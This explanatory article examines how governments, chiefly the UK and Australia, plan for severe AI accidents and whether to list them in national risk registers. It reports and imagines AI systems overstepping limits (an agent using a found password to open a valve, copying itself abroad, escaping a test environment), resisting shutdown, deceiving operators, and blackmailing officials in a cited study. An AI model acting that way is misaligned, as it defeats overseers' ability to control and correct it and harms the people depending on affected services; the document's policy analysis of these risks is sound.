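# Government crisis plans for severe AI accidents, and the listing of AI in national risk registers

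## What crisis plans and national risk registers do

Governments do much of their emergency preparation in two kinds of document. A crisis plan sets out in advance who leads in a given kind of emergency, whom they call, what responders may do and who may authorise it. A national risk register is a government's published assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The British register includes scores for each risk's likelihood and potential harm. Governments have long planned in this way for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power grid failures. Whether accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) belong in either document is a newer question, and the answer depends on what an AI accident is and what the documents are for.

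### AI accidents, misuse and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, whether or not anyone intended it. It is an accident if nobody intended the harm, and misuse if somebody used the AI system to cause the harm intentionally. Governments at the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, signed a declaration that makes much the same distinction, between "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". The House of Lords Library quotes these phrases in a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026.

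Accidents are easiest to picture with AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers and networks instead of only answering questions. Suppose a water company uses an agent to order treatment chemicals. The agent misreads a unit and orders a tenth of what the treatment plant needs, and a town loses safe drinking water for three days. The agent failed at its task even though it stayed within its instructions and permissions.

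Suppose instead that the company lets an agent read the pressure sensors but not change anything. The operators ask it to help keep the pressure steady, so it finds a password in a maintenance file, uses the password to open a valve, and floods a pumping station. The agent has exceeded its authority. If it has also copied itself onto rented machines abroad and keeps sending commands after the company cancels its access, this is loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

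These cases are invented, but researchers have seen AI models exceed their authority in laboratory experiments. In a 2025 study summarised by the House of Lords Library, researchers gave models harmless business goals inside a hypothetical company and put them under stress. The models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

Small changes to the valve example would put it in other categories. If an engineer had noticed the open valve within a minute and shut it, the event would have been a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. If a saboteur had told the agent to open the valve, it would have been misuse, though the pumping station would still have flooded.

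Whether harm from AI counts as an accident or misuse depends on what people intended. An agent that deceives its operators in order to keep running still causes an accident if no person wanted the harm. Ken McCallum, the head of the UK's domestic security service MI5, said similarly in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. People might also deliberately design a system to be hard to control. This is misuse if they built it to attack others. If they only wanted to protect the system from interference, and it then did damage they never wanted, it would still count as an accident, and probably one of the harder ones to stop.

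Definitions of loss of control differ a good deal. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that some turn on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others apply only when nobody has a clear path to regaining control. Some implicitly take in failures that already happen with current systems. Others implicitly reserve the term for highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Apollo's researchers therefore set definitions aside and looked at scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared these on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They ended with three bands:

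- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but falls short of the economic threshold that US authorities use to mark out national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A government crisis plan is most useful for bounded loss of control. Ordinary management can handle most deviations, and no one would be left to carry out a plan after human extinction.

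According to the House of Lords Library, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 divides loss of control into passive and active forms. In the passive form, people stop overseeing the AI system properly because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active form, the system undermines human control. Passive loss of control could build up over years without any single event for emergency planners to respond to. In a 2025 study commissioned by the UK government, the research organisation RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Without these, two departments could disagree about whether the same misbehaving agent was an emergency.

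### What a crisis plan contains and what sets it off

Officials writing a plan for the flooded pumping station would need to name the department in charge and list whom to call at the water company, the AI system's developer and the cloud computing providers. They would also need to decide who could order a system offline, and under what law.

Government plans for AI accidents would also need a threshold, since most accidents never reach a national government. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework defines a crisis as "an event that requires an immediate Australian Government response outside business-as-usual arrangements". The response is meant to manage acute consequences, potential or realised, and to limit further harm. A crisis may be natural, human-induced or technology-caused, which is broad enough to include an AI accident, though the phrase does not mention AI. It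 may cause wide-ranging harm across several sectors or jurisdictions, or significant harm in one. The harm may be to lives, property, the environment, national security or critical infrastructure, and the definition also covers effects on public trust in government institutions.

This definition depends mainly on the response an event needs and very little on its cause. Because it counts potential consequences, officials could also act on an AI agent that is still running and has not yet done any damage. The definition contains no number or measurement that would settle whether a crisis exists, so somebody has to judge that ordinary arrangements no longer suffice. The Australian Government acknowledges this, describing its approach as scalable and stating that there is no standardised response.

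Some triggers are more specific. The UK government sends an Emergency Alert to mobile phones when there is a live or imminent risk to life and people need specific instructions. On 8 January 2026, during a month of damaging storms, it sent two alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. Weather suits this kind of trigger because forecasters measure it continuously and have agreed on what counts as severe.

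In the UK, ministers and officials coordinate the central response to a crisis through COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a system in which a lead government department is responsible for each particular risk. The department with day-to-day responsibility for an issue or sector identifies its serious risks and makes sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place, with support from other departments. The reasoning is that the people who already have the expertise, relationships and legal powers should lead when something goes wrong.

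The system works best when a risk clearly belongs to one department, and an AI accident might not. If an AI agent disrupts the water supply, the department responsible for water knows the pipes and the water companies, while the department responsible for technology knows the AI developers. A government can decide in its plan which of them leads, so that it doesn't have to decide during the accident.

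### How a risk enters the UK register

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

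Each risk starts as a proposal, and officials consult experts across the UK and devolved governments, in the scientific community and outside government. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how an earlier version of the process screened proposals. A cross-government steering group asked whether the proposed scenario had consequences that no other risk in the assessment captured, and whether it was significantly more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. The group also considered where the scenario would probably sit on the matrix of likelihood and impact, and how adding it would affect contingency planning. Proposals that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review" for later consideration. The question about unique consequences is the hard one for AI accidents, because the flooding of a pumping station has much the same effects whether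 an AI system or something else caused it.

Each risk then gets a lead department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario with the help of experts. This is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, it is a two-week event in a large urban area, with essential services such as electricity out for several weeks. The rest of the process depends on the scenario, and a narrow one can mislead. Before Covid-19, for example, the government had built its pandemic scenario around influenza. It has since broadened its approach to include all five routes by which diseases spread.

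The department next estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious risks. The shorter period is used because malicious threats can change much more quickly. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2% to 1%, 3 means 1% to 5%, 4 means 5% to 25%, and 5 means above 25%. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely.

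How officials would assess an AI risk therefore depends on whether they class it as an accident or misuse. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the targets' vulnerability. For an accident, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. They also assess the two over different periods, so the same score implies different yearly odds. If the chance is constant from year to year, a score of 4 means roughly 1% to 6% a year for an accident and 2.5% to 13% a year for an attack.

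Impact has its own five-point scale. The department scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines these into one overall score. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives example figures for three of the indicators, and the 2026 guide names each level.

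| Impact score | Name | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original. The 2026 edition appears to use the same scale. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that a "moderate" risk means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Each level represents several times more harm than the one below it, so if a department is unsure whether an AI accident would kill 50 people or 500, its possible scores differ by only one point.

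Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review the department's work, looking for uncertain areas and inconsistent scores. A department can submit a score it is unsure of, but every score carries a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the analysis. The register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point.

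The government finally publishes a reduced version of its assessment. In its *Risk assessment methodology*, the Cabinet Office explains that it groups some of the most sensitive risks by theme and plots only their average position. It also leaves out a small amount of highly sensitive information for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. The public register therefore does not show everything the government has assessed.

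Scores can change greatly between editions. Officials rated the impact of a water infrastructure failure at the lowest level in the 2025 matrix and at the highest in the 2026 guide, because further analysis had shown much more significant effects on essential services than they had expected. New entries often follow events. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage. Ministers cited the outage in the 2025 register, and in 2026 the government added a risk called "digital resilience failure" that draws on its lessons. Infosecurity Magazine reported the new risk's likelihood as between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact as between moderate and catastrophic. Evidently the government will list a technological accident even when its estimates are very wide.

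### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers only acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, are long-term pressures that erode security, the economy or the way people live. The government has classed AI as a chronic risk since 2023.

The UK government removed chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. In *About the National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office says it did this to make the register more usable, because the people who use it plan for emergencies and need discrete events to plan for. The assessment method was another reason, since a percentage chance within five years makes much less sense for a trend that is already under way than for a flood. The government now assesses chronic risks separately,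 by thinking through possible futures and the connections between systems. It published the results in the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven themes.

Chronic and acute risks overlap. Climate change is a chronic risk, but the floods and heatwaves it worsens are acute risks with their own entries and scores. The UK government now requires the owner of each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in it and make it worse. AI can therefore affect the score of a cyberattack or a power failure without having its own entry. The description of a chronic risk fits the growing use of AI across the economy, but not a sudden accident such as an AI agent flooding a pumping station.

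### What a listing sets in motion

Once a risk is in the register, a named department has to take responsibility for it, maintain a scenario for it and justify its scores to experts. The government uses the underlying assessment to develop plans for the most severe risks. The entry also lists the capabilities responders would need, and businesses can use it to check their own arrangements.

National risk registers also affect local planning. England has 38 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other local bodies, and such forums publish risk registers for their own areas. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), the partnership for Staffordshire and Stoke-on-Trent, takes its risk information and scores from the national register wherever possible. Its table also lists what is in place locally to respond to each risk. If the national register has no entry for AI accidents,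 a local planner who works this way has no score to copy and no prompt to list local response arrangements.

Listing a risk, however, gives nobody new legal powers and does not commit the government to a separate plan for it. The Cabinet Office describes the assessment as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. Officials choose risks that represent the wider range, identify the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and build general capabilities to deal with those consequences. Under this all-hazards approach, a risk can stay in the register for years while the government relies mostly on general arrangements to prepare for it.

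Governments can also plan for risks that are not on a register. The UK had a five-year national action plan for antimicrobial resistance even after that risk had left the register, though the plan was more a prevention programme than a crisis plan. The COBR Directorate, the part of the Cabinet Office that handles both resilience and crisis response, monitors risks continuously and chooses which ones to prioritise for preparation, including contingency plans.

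A government therefore has to decide separately whether to write a dedicated crisis plan for AI accidents and whether to list them in its national risk register. With only a plan, ministers and central officials may know what to do, but local responders have no scenario to prepare for. Listing the risk gives local responders a scenario and a score, but without a plan, the government may not have decided who can order an AI system shut down.

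## The case for a dedicated AI crisis plan

People who want a separate crisis plan for AI usually argue that prevention can fail, that emergency managers do not know the people a government would need, that the useful responses depend on decisions made beforehand, and that planning costs little compared with the harm. A reader could accept some of these premises and reject others, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

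### The four premises

Developers try to prevent accidents mainly by testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, but both can miss problems. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that models may behave differently in tests than in use, that independent evaluators check little of the developers' work, and that outsiders can modify an openly released model with hardly any oversight. Governments could demand more of developers, but some supporters of planning doubt that they will. Tommy Shaffer Shane, director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told TIME in September 2025 that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want".

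This premise does not require a disaster to be likely. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) based their argument on plausibility rather than certainty, noting that governments already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form the next one will take. That is reasonable, but governments cannot write plans for every plausible hazard, so the other premises are needed to justify one for AI.

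One reason for a dedicated plan is that the people who understand AI systems rarely meet the people who manage emergencies. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the Australian policy organisation Good Ancestors, make this point in *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article for The Strategist. Australia brings governments and industry together in a crisis through its National Coordination Mechanism. AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) do not know this system, and Grundy and Sadler argue that they should learn about it before a crisis. The think tank Chatham House adds that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, so officials who cannot reach them may not understand what is happening.

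*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites Chatham House's work on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, people built the response networks during the crisis rather than beforehand. Building them late mainly causes delay, and how much that matters depends on how fast the accident moves.

Supporters also argue that officials cannot improvise the response. Someone who wants to switch off an AI system needs to know who may order it, who can physically do it and what else will stop working. Shaffer Shane fears that ministers will pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". California, New York and the European Union now make companies report incidents, but those rules do not solve this problem. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that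 reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to test how much a government could improvise in an AI crisis. They listed 65 things a state might need to do, such as containing a deployed model, and rated 13 of them against a library of invented scenarios. For each of the 13, they asked whether a generally competent government could do it in time without specific preparation, and they judged that 12 would need preparation. They describe these results as preliminary. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two for each item, so the pilot is better evidence of what informed people expect than of what governments can do.

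The premise about cost is strongest for the simplest measures. Mengesha and colleagues think two of them would need almost no new spending: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts a government already has among AI companies and foreign regulators. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI accident would cost £1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening within five years. The expected loss is £10 million, so a plan that cut the damage by a tenth would be worth £1 million over those five years, not counting any lives saved. That would pay for a couple of officials and an annual exercise, but not for a large standing unit or inspectors inside every AI company. Those would be justified only if the accident were more likely or more damaging, or the plan more effective.

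### What the main proposals ask for

Five proposals published between July 2024 and February 2026 set out the case for a dedicated AI crisis plan in detail. All five cover more than accidents, and they differ on how separate an AI plan should be from other crisis plans.

Wasil and colleagues wrote the earliest paper on the subject, about the US federal government. They described three scenarios, asked how officials would detect and respond to each one, and listed the gaps in the government's preparedness. Two scenarios involve misuse: a foreign state steals a powerful model, and users make a biological weapon with AI. The third, a loss of control, begins inside an AI company that uses its own system to speed up AI research tenfold. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses for fear of losing ground to less careful competitors, and the researchers gradually stop understanding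 the experiments the system runs.

In that situation, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt development, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and convene experts, all within 48 hours. To prepare for this, they recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, plans with defined triggers, and drills. Their method shows what officials would lack if the scenario happened, but not how likely it is. They concede that their particular takeover story seems "quite unlikely".

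Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2025, looked only at loss of control and gave developers more of the work. They based their case on warning signs that researchers have seen in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment might fail if a system gained significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They also said governments should consider compulsory incident reporting and protect employees who report concerns.

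The Centre for Long-Term Resilience aimed its September 2025 report at a planned British AI bill and made 34 proposals. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the four aims of the report's framework as anticipating, preventing, preparing for and responding to threats. The Centre modelled its approach on the UK's Biological Security Strategy and took its main lesson from Covid-19, which showed the value of preparing for unlikely events with very large effects. It asked for incident reporting, emergency powers over AI companies, and regular exercises that include those companies. It also argued that by preparing for the consequences of AI without regulating the models themselves, a government might avoid the hostility that the EU's AI Act has met in Washington.

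In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) makes a similar appeal to a US administration that dislikes regulation. It argues that preparedness protects innovation, because a catastrophic AI incident could turn the public against the technology, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. It recommends contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, regular tabletop exercises (discussion-based rehearsals of an invented crisis) and a review after each incident. But it does not go as far as proposing a separate national plan, and would instead have AI companies help update the government's existing cyber playbooks. Eight months later, OpenAI disclosed what CNAS described as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their isolated testing environment. The models gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into an outside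 system, so there is now a real incident, as well as scenarios, to support the premise that prevention can fail.

Grundy and Sadler make the clearest request for a dedicated plan. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government committed to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. Grundy and Sadler would make AI incidents a named category in that framework, with their own plan, as China has done. They argue that officials will otherwise default to cyber arrangements that suit AI poorly. They also want the government to review its critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers the operators of high-end AI computing.

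### What a plan would contain

The proposals overlap enough to suggest a model plan. It would start with triggers graded by severity. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article by Matthews, describes the US government's six-level scale for cyber incidents. A level one incident is unlikely to have wider consequences. At level three, officials expect a measurable impact on areas such as public safety or the economy, and a level five incident poses an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. In an AI plan, low levels could prompt telephone calls, while shutdowns could be reserved for high levels.

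The threshold for contacting the government can be very low. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to make a written case about a system's national security risks before releasing it, and to tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakened that case. Thresholds for drastic action are harder to write. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 commentary, criticises recent Californian and congressional proposals for relying on phrases such as "serious and immediate danger", and suggests observable signs instead, such as a model acting outside its test environment. Officials may still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, so the plan has to specify who decides.

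A crisis plan also has to name a lead minister and a deputy for each type of AI emergency. In an emergency that affects patients, one workable split would make the technology minister responsible for the AI system and the health minister responsible for patients, with the technology minister chairing the response until the system is under control. Chatham House proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises as technical authorities, which would help ministers when companies disagree about what has gone wrong.

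The contact list should name people who answer the phone at night, including duty engineers at AI developers, cloud companies and data centres, and staff at the safety institute and the regulators of services that depend on AI. Grundy and Sadler propose building these relationships through Australia's existing critical infrastructure networks and telling participants in advance what the government might ask of them.

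Grundy and Sadler also list the main responses that a plan should cover. The table below uses their list, and its other columns illustrate what officials would have to fill in.

| Response | Who carries it out | Who might authorise it | Possible knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system's settings, for example by removing its permission to alter records | Developer, or the organisation using the system | Duty manager at that organisation | Staff do part of the work by hand |
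| Pause the service or return to an earlier version | Developer | Developer, after telling the government | Old faults return, or recent data becomes unreadable |
| Isolate affected systems from the network | Organisation using the system | Sector regulator | Linked services stop receiving data |
| Restrict access to the model | Developer | Lead minister | Every service built on the model stops, including those that work properly |
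| Cut off computing power | Cloud company or data centre | Lead minister and head of government | Unrelated customers lose service too |

The authority a crisis plan assigns is only useful if the law supports it. In September 2026, British ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Chatham House would combine any such powers with judicial limits and strict transparency to prevent misuse.

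Some responses should begin without waiting for a minister's decision. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control. These are automatic interventions, set up in advance and easy to reset, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. They suit accidents because the problem stops once a breaker cuts the connection between the systems involved. An AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures for that case. He calls such a case "adversarial" rather than accidental, but it is still an accident in the sense used here if no person intended the harm. A plan for AI accidents would therefore need both circuit breakers and escalating measures.

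The last column of the table may affect decisions the most. Hospitals, banks and water companies increasingly build AI into their work. A minister who does not know what a shutdown would break may refuse to order one, or may order one that does more damage than the accident. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to authorise emergency shutdowns if they know the side effects are manageable. For each important system, officials would need to know how to disable it, how long that takes and how long the people who depend on it can manage without it.

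Many of the companies and computers involved in an AI crisis will be abroad. Grundy and Sadler want direct lines to foreign counterparts, especially in the United States. CNAS would include adversaries in discussions of how to respond to incidents in real time. Chatham House compares such back-channels to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

Governments need to prepare separately for public communication because AI tools can spread false information during a crisis. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes a study based on 25 expert interviews and a simulated security incident. The researchers recommended severity thresholds for such information threats and formal data-sharing with AI companies. In an AI accident, people may also ask a chatbot what is happening, and that chatbot may run on the model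 that has failed.

Finally, officials have to rehearse. RAND already runs exercises in which participants play the US president's senior national security advisers responding to a crisis involving advanced AI. Those exercises test top-level strategy, but a crisis plan also needs operational drills with hospitals, banks and cloud companies, which would probably reveal many problems. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organisations have tested their cyber response plans but few have updated them for AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries, has separate criteria for having an emergency plan that covers AI and for holding exercises with AI scenarios, so a country cannot meet both with a document alone.

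### An illustration: one agent fails in hospitals and banks

The following case is invented, and its timings are guesses. A foreign company sells an AI agent that many hospitals use to file test results and many banks use to check payments. Overnight, the company releases a faulty update that makes the agent treat people with the same surname and date of birth as one person and start merging their records.

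- Hour 0, 6 a.m. Nurses at two hospitals find blood results in the wrong patients' files. At a bank, several thousand salary payments fail. Each organisation suspects its own computers.
- Hour 1. A third hospital reports the problem, and the health department's duty officer notices that all three use the same agent. Under the plan, one AI system failing in three organisations is enough to start telephone calls. The officer rings the banking regulator, who recognises the fault.
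- Hour 2. The officer reaches the developer's night engineer, who confirms the update. The AI safety institute starts trying to reproduce the fault.
- Hour 3. The technology minister chairs a call as lead minister. Switching the agent off everywhere looks safest, but the list of knock-on effects shows that four hospitals no longer have the staff to file results by hand. The minister asks the developer to remove the agent's permission to change hospital records, so that staff can still read them. The banks have a manual fallback and switch the agent off.
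- Hour 4. The developer makes the change. Eleven hospitals bought the agent through a reseller that is missing from the contact list, and their records go on merging until officials telephone each one. Ministers use radio and text messages to tell patients to keep their appointments and bank customers not to send payments twice.
- Hour 6. The developer proposes returning to the previous version. A foreign government warns that this made things worse there, because the old version could not read the merged records and deleted them. The minister rejects the idea.
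- Hour 10. The developer supplies a repaired version. The safety institute tests it, and one hospital runs it for two hours before the others follow.
- Hour 24. Most hospitals and banks have the agent back. Staff will spend weeks separating the merged records, and officials begin a review with the missing reseller.

In this story, the plan helps most in hours 1 to 3, when it puts the hospitals in touch with the banks and leads the minister to decide against a total shutdown. It doesn't help produce the repair, and capable officials might have reached the same decisions without it, several hours later. If the agent had merged every record within ten minutes, most of the plan would have been irrelevant, and only an automatic limit on the number of changes the agent could make would have helped.

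### Whether planning weakens prevention or gives false comfort

Experts who spend time preparing for accidents have less time to prevent them. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare this choice to fire safety and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each capability level.

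A critic could argue that crisis plans do harm, because ministers who have one will feel freer to let risky systems spread. Zhang and colleagues do not go that far, but Shaffer Shane's argument gives the objection some support, because it proposes preparedness to a government that has already decided against regulating the models.

Supporters can reply that crisis planning and prevention help each other. Prevention is one of the four aims in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's framework. If an exercise reveals that a hospital has no manual fallback, managers have a reason to add one before anything goes wrong, and incident reports help developers as well as emergency managers. Supporters also put prevention first where a response could not work. Wasil and colleagues say that nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has them, so most preparation for that threat should be preventive.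 The reply is persuasive for contact lists and exercises, which need few resources, but weaker where the same few specialists would have to do both planning and prevention.

The worry about false comfort has a precedent. The UK based its pandemic planning on influenza and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. An AI plan built around one imagined accident could fail in the same way, so Mengesha and colleagues would test each government capability against many different scenarios and revise the scenarios as the technology changes.

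Their pilot also suggests that a plan with too few capabilities could make little difference. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government with only half might be no better off than one with none. Mobilising institutions was useful in more scenarios than almost anything else, but it was decisive in only 4% of them, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system. These are the same preliminary ratings as before, and the exact figures should be given little weight. Still, they suggest that a government with a lead minister and a good contact list but no tested way to stop an AI system would be ready for the failing hospital agent and poorly prepared for any system that resisted being switched off.

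## The case for relying on existing emergency arrangements

A government could instead handle AI accidents through the arrangements it already uses for power cuts, epidemics and cyberattacks. Australia has done this so far, and in 2026 it had to apply those arrangements to a real AI incident. The argument for this approach starts from the fact that emergency responders deal mostly with the effects of an incident on people and services, and much less with its cause.

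### Consequences, causes and boundaries

A government that has prepared for a long power cut has also done much of its preparation for an AI accident that causes one. Whether a storm, a saboteur or a faulty AI agent cuts off a city's power, hospitals need fuel for their generators, people who use ventilators at home need somewhere to go, and shops cannot take card payments. Responders need the same vehicles, training and radio channels in each case. The government can prepare this way without predicting the accident, which is an advantage because AI changes every few months.

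Responders also tend to learn the cause of an incident late. In late 2026, the United States had a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and disruption at several banks. Matthews reports that US officials had no evidence that the wider series of incidents was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, called it "a mixture of attacks and outages", and said some of the outages happened because companies rushed out security updates without enough testing. If the government had kept separate plans for attacks, software failures and AI accidents, officials would have had to identify the cause before choosing a plan.

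Every extra plan also adds possible overlaps with the others, and officials need to know which plan applies and which minister leads when two kinds of emergency coincide. Australia's crisis framework lists 13 specific hazards, which makes 78 possible pairs, and a fourteenth would add 13 more. Most pairs hardly matter because the two hazards rarely coincide, as with an oil spill and an outbreak of animal disease. But an AI accident could cause a power cut, a train crash or a radiation leak, and each time two ministers would have a claim to lead.

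Existing regulators also know their sectors. A medicines regulator knows how hospitals can manage without a faulty device, and a banking regulator knows how long a bank can go without processing payments. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025, relies heavily on this point, arguing that departments and regulators "remain best placed to assess AI uses and harms in their specific ...". For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration already oversees AI in medical device software, and the financial regulators give banks and insurers guidance on AI and operational risk.

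The argument from expertise is strongest when an accident stays within one sector. If the same AI agent fails in hospitals and banks at once, each regulator sees only part of the problem, and someone has to combine their information. In Australia, that would happen under the national crisis framework.

### How Australia organises its response

Australia's states and territories respond first to emergencies within their borders. The federal government joins in when a crisis exceeds a state's capacity, affects several states or falls outside state responsibilities. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) maintains the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which sets out how the federal government does this and is meant to prepare it for "the full spectrum of hazards".

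The September 2024 version names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official for each listed hazard. The coordinating agency has to write a national plan for the hazard, rehearse it, and keep enough trained staff to carry it out. The table shows some of the entries.

| Hazard | Lead minister | Coordinating agency | National plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | Cyber security | Department of Home Affairs | Australian Cyber Response Plan |
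| Energy supply crisis | Energy | Energy and climate department | Separate plans for liquid fuel, gas and electricity |
| Public health crisis | Health | Health department | National Health Emergency Response Arrangements |
| Radiological or nuclear incident | Health | Radiation protection agency | Radiological and Nuclear Events Plan |
| Space weather | Emergency management | National Emergency Management Agency | Space Weather Plan |
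| Novel or ambiguous hazard | Emergency management, by default | National Emergency Management Agency, by default | None |

AI is not a listed hazard. If a crisis matches none of the listed hazards, PM&C and the National Emergency Management Agency choose a coordinating agency based on where the effects mainly fall. They can choose a different agency as the effects spread, and the original agency then keeps managing its own sector.

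Officials also assign each crisis to one of four tiers, according to its severity and complexity. At Tier 1 the coordinating agency only offers support, and at Tiers 2 and 3 it coordinates the federal response. At Tier 4, which is for extreme to catastrophic crises of any kind, the National Emergency Management Agency takes over coordination and the prime minister becomes lead minister. The prime minister can advise the Governor-General to declare a national emergency if harm in Australia is nationally significant, even if the emergency is occurring abroad. That could matter for an AI system that runs on foreign computers, although a declaration helps only where ministers already have legal powers to act.

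The National Coordination Mechanism is a meeting of senior officials to which the National Emergency Management Agency can invite states, companies and charities from sectors such as energy, water, telecommunications, health and banking. The government describes it as "flexible, scalable and vector-agnostic", meaning that officials can convene it whatever caused the crisis. States and companies can also ask for a meeting.

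In a hypothetical case, several electricity distributors use the same AI agent, which starts disconnecting substations during a heatwave. State emergency services respond first. The energy minister leads because the visible problem is a loss of power, and officials turn to the electricity plan. The National Coordination Mechanism puts the distributors in touch with hospitals, telephone companies and banks. They can all do this without knowing about the agent. Four hours later, engineers trace the disconnections to the agent. Officials now need to reach its developer and find out whether water companies use it too, but the framework makes nobody responsible for knowing whom to call.

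The entry for novel hazards only partly fills this gap, because it assigns a minister and an agency but provides no plan. The framework also defines novel hazards as those the government "has not anticipated". The government had anticipated AI incidents in print by December 2025, so the entry may not cover them.

### What the auditors found

In an October 2024 audit of the framework, Australia's Auditor-General concluded that PM&C had developed a "largely appropriate framework for responding to crises". Earlier versions had not clearly defined who was responsible for what, and their triggers for federal coordination were too broad to guide anyone. The auditors judged the September 2024 version clearer on responsibilities and thought its four tiers should make responses more flexible.

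The auditors' favourable verdict covers only the framework's design. The new version was a month old, and they did not examine operational responses or how the framework had worked during Covid-19. Between 2020 and 2023, officials used earlier versions in the pandemic, in floods and cyclones, and after data breaches at the insurer Medibank and the lender Latitude Financial. That record shows that officials can use the same arrangements for very different crises, but not how much better or worse specialised arrangements would have worked.

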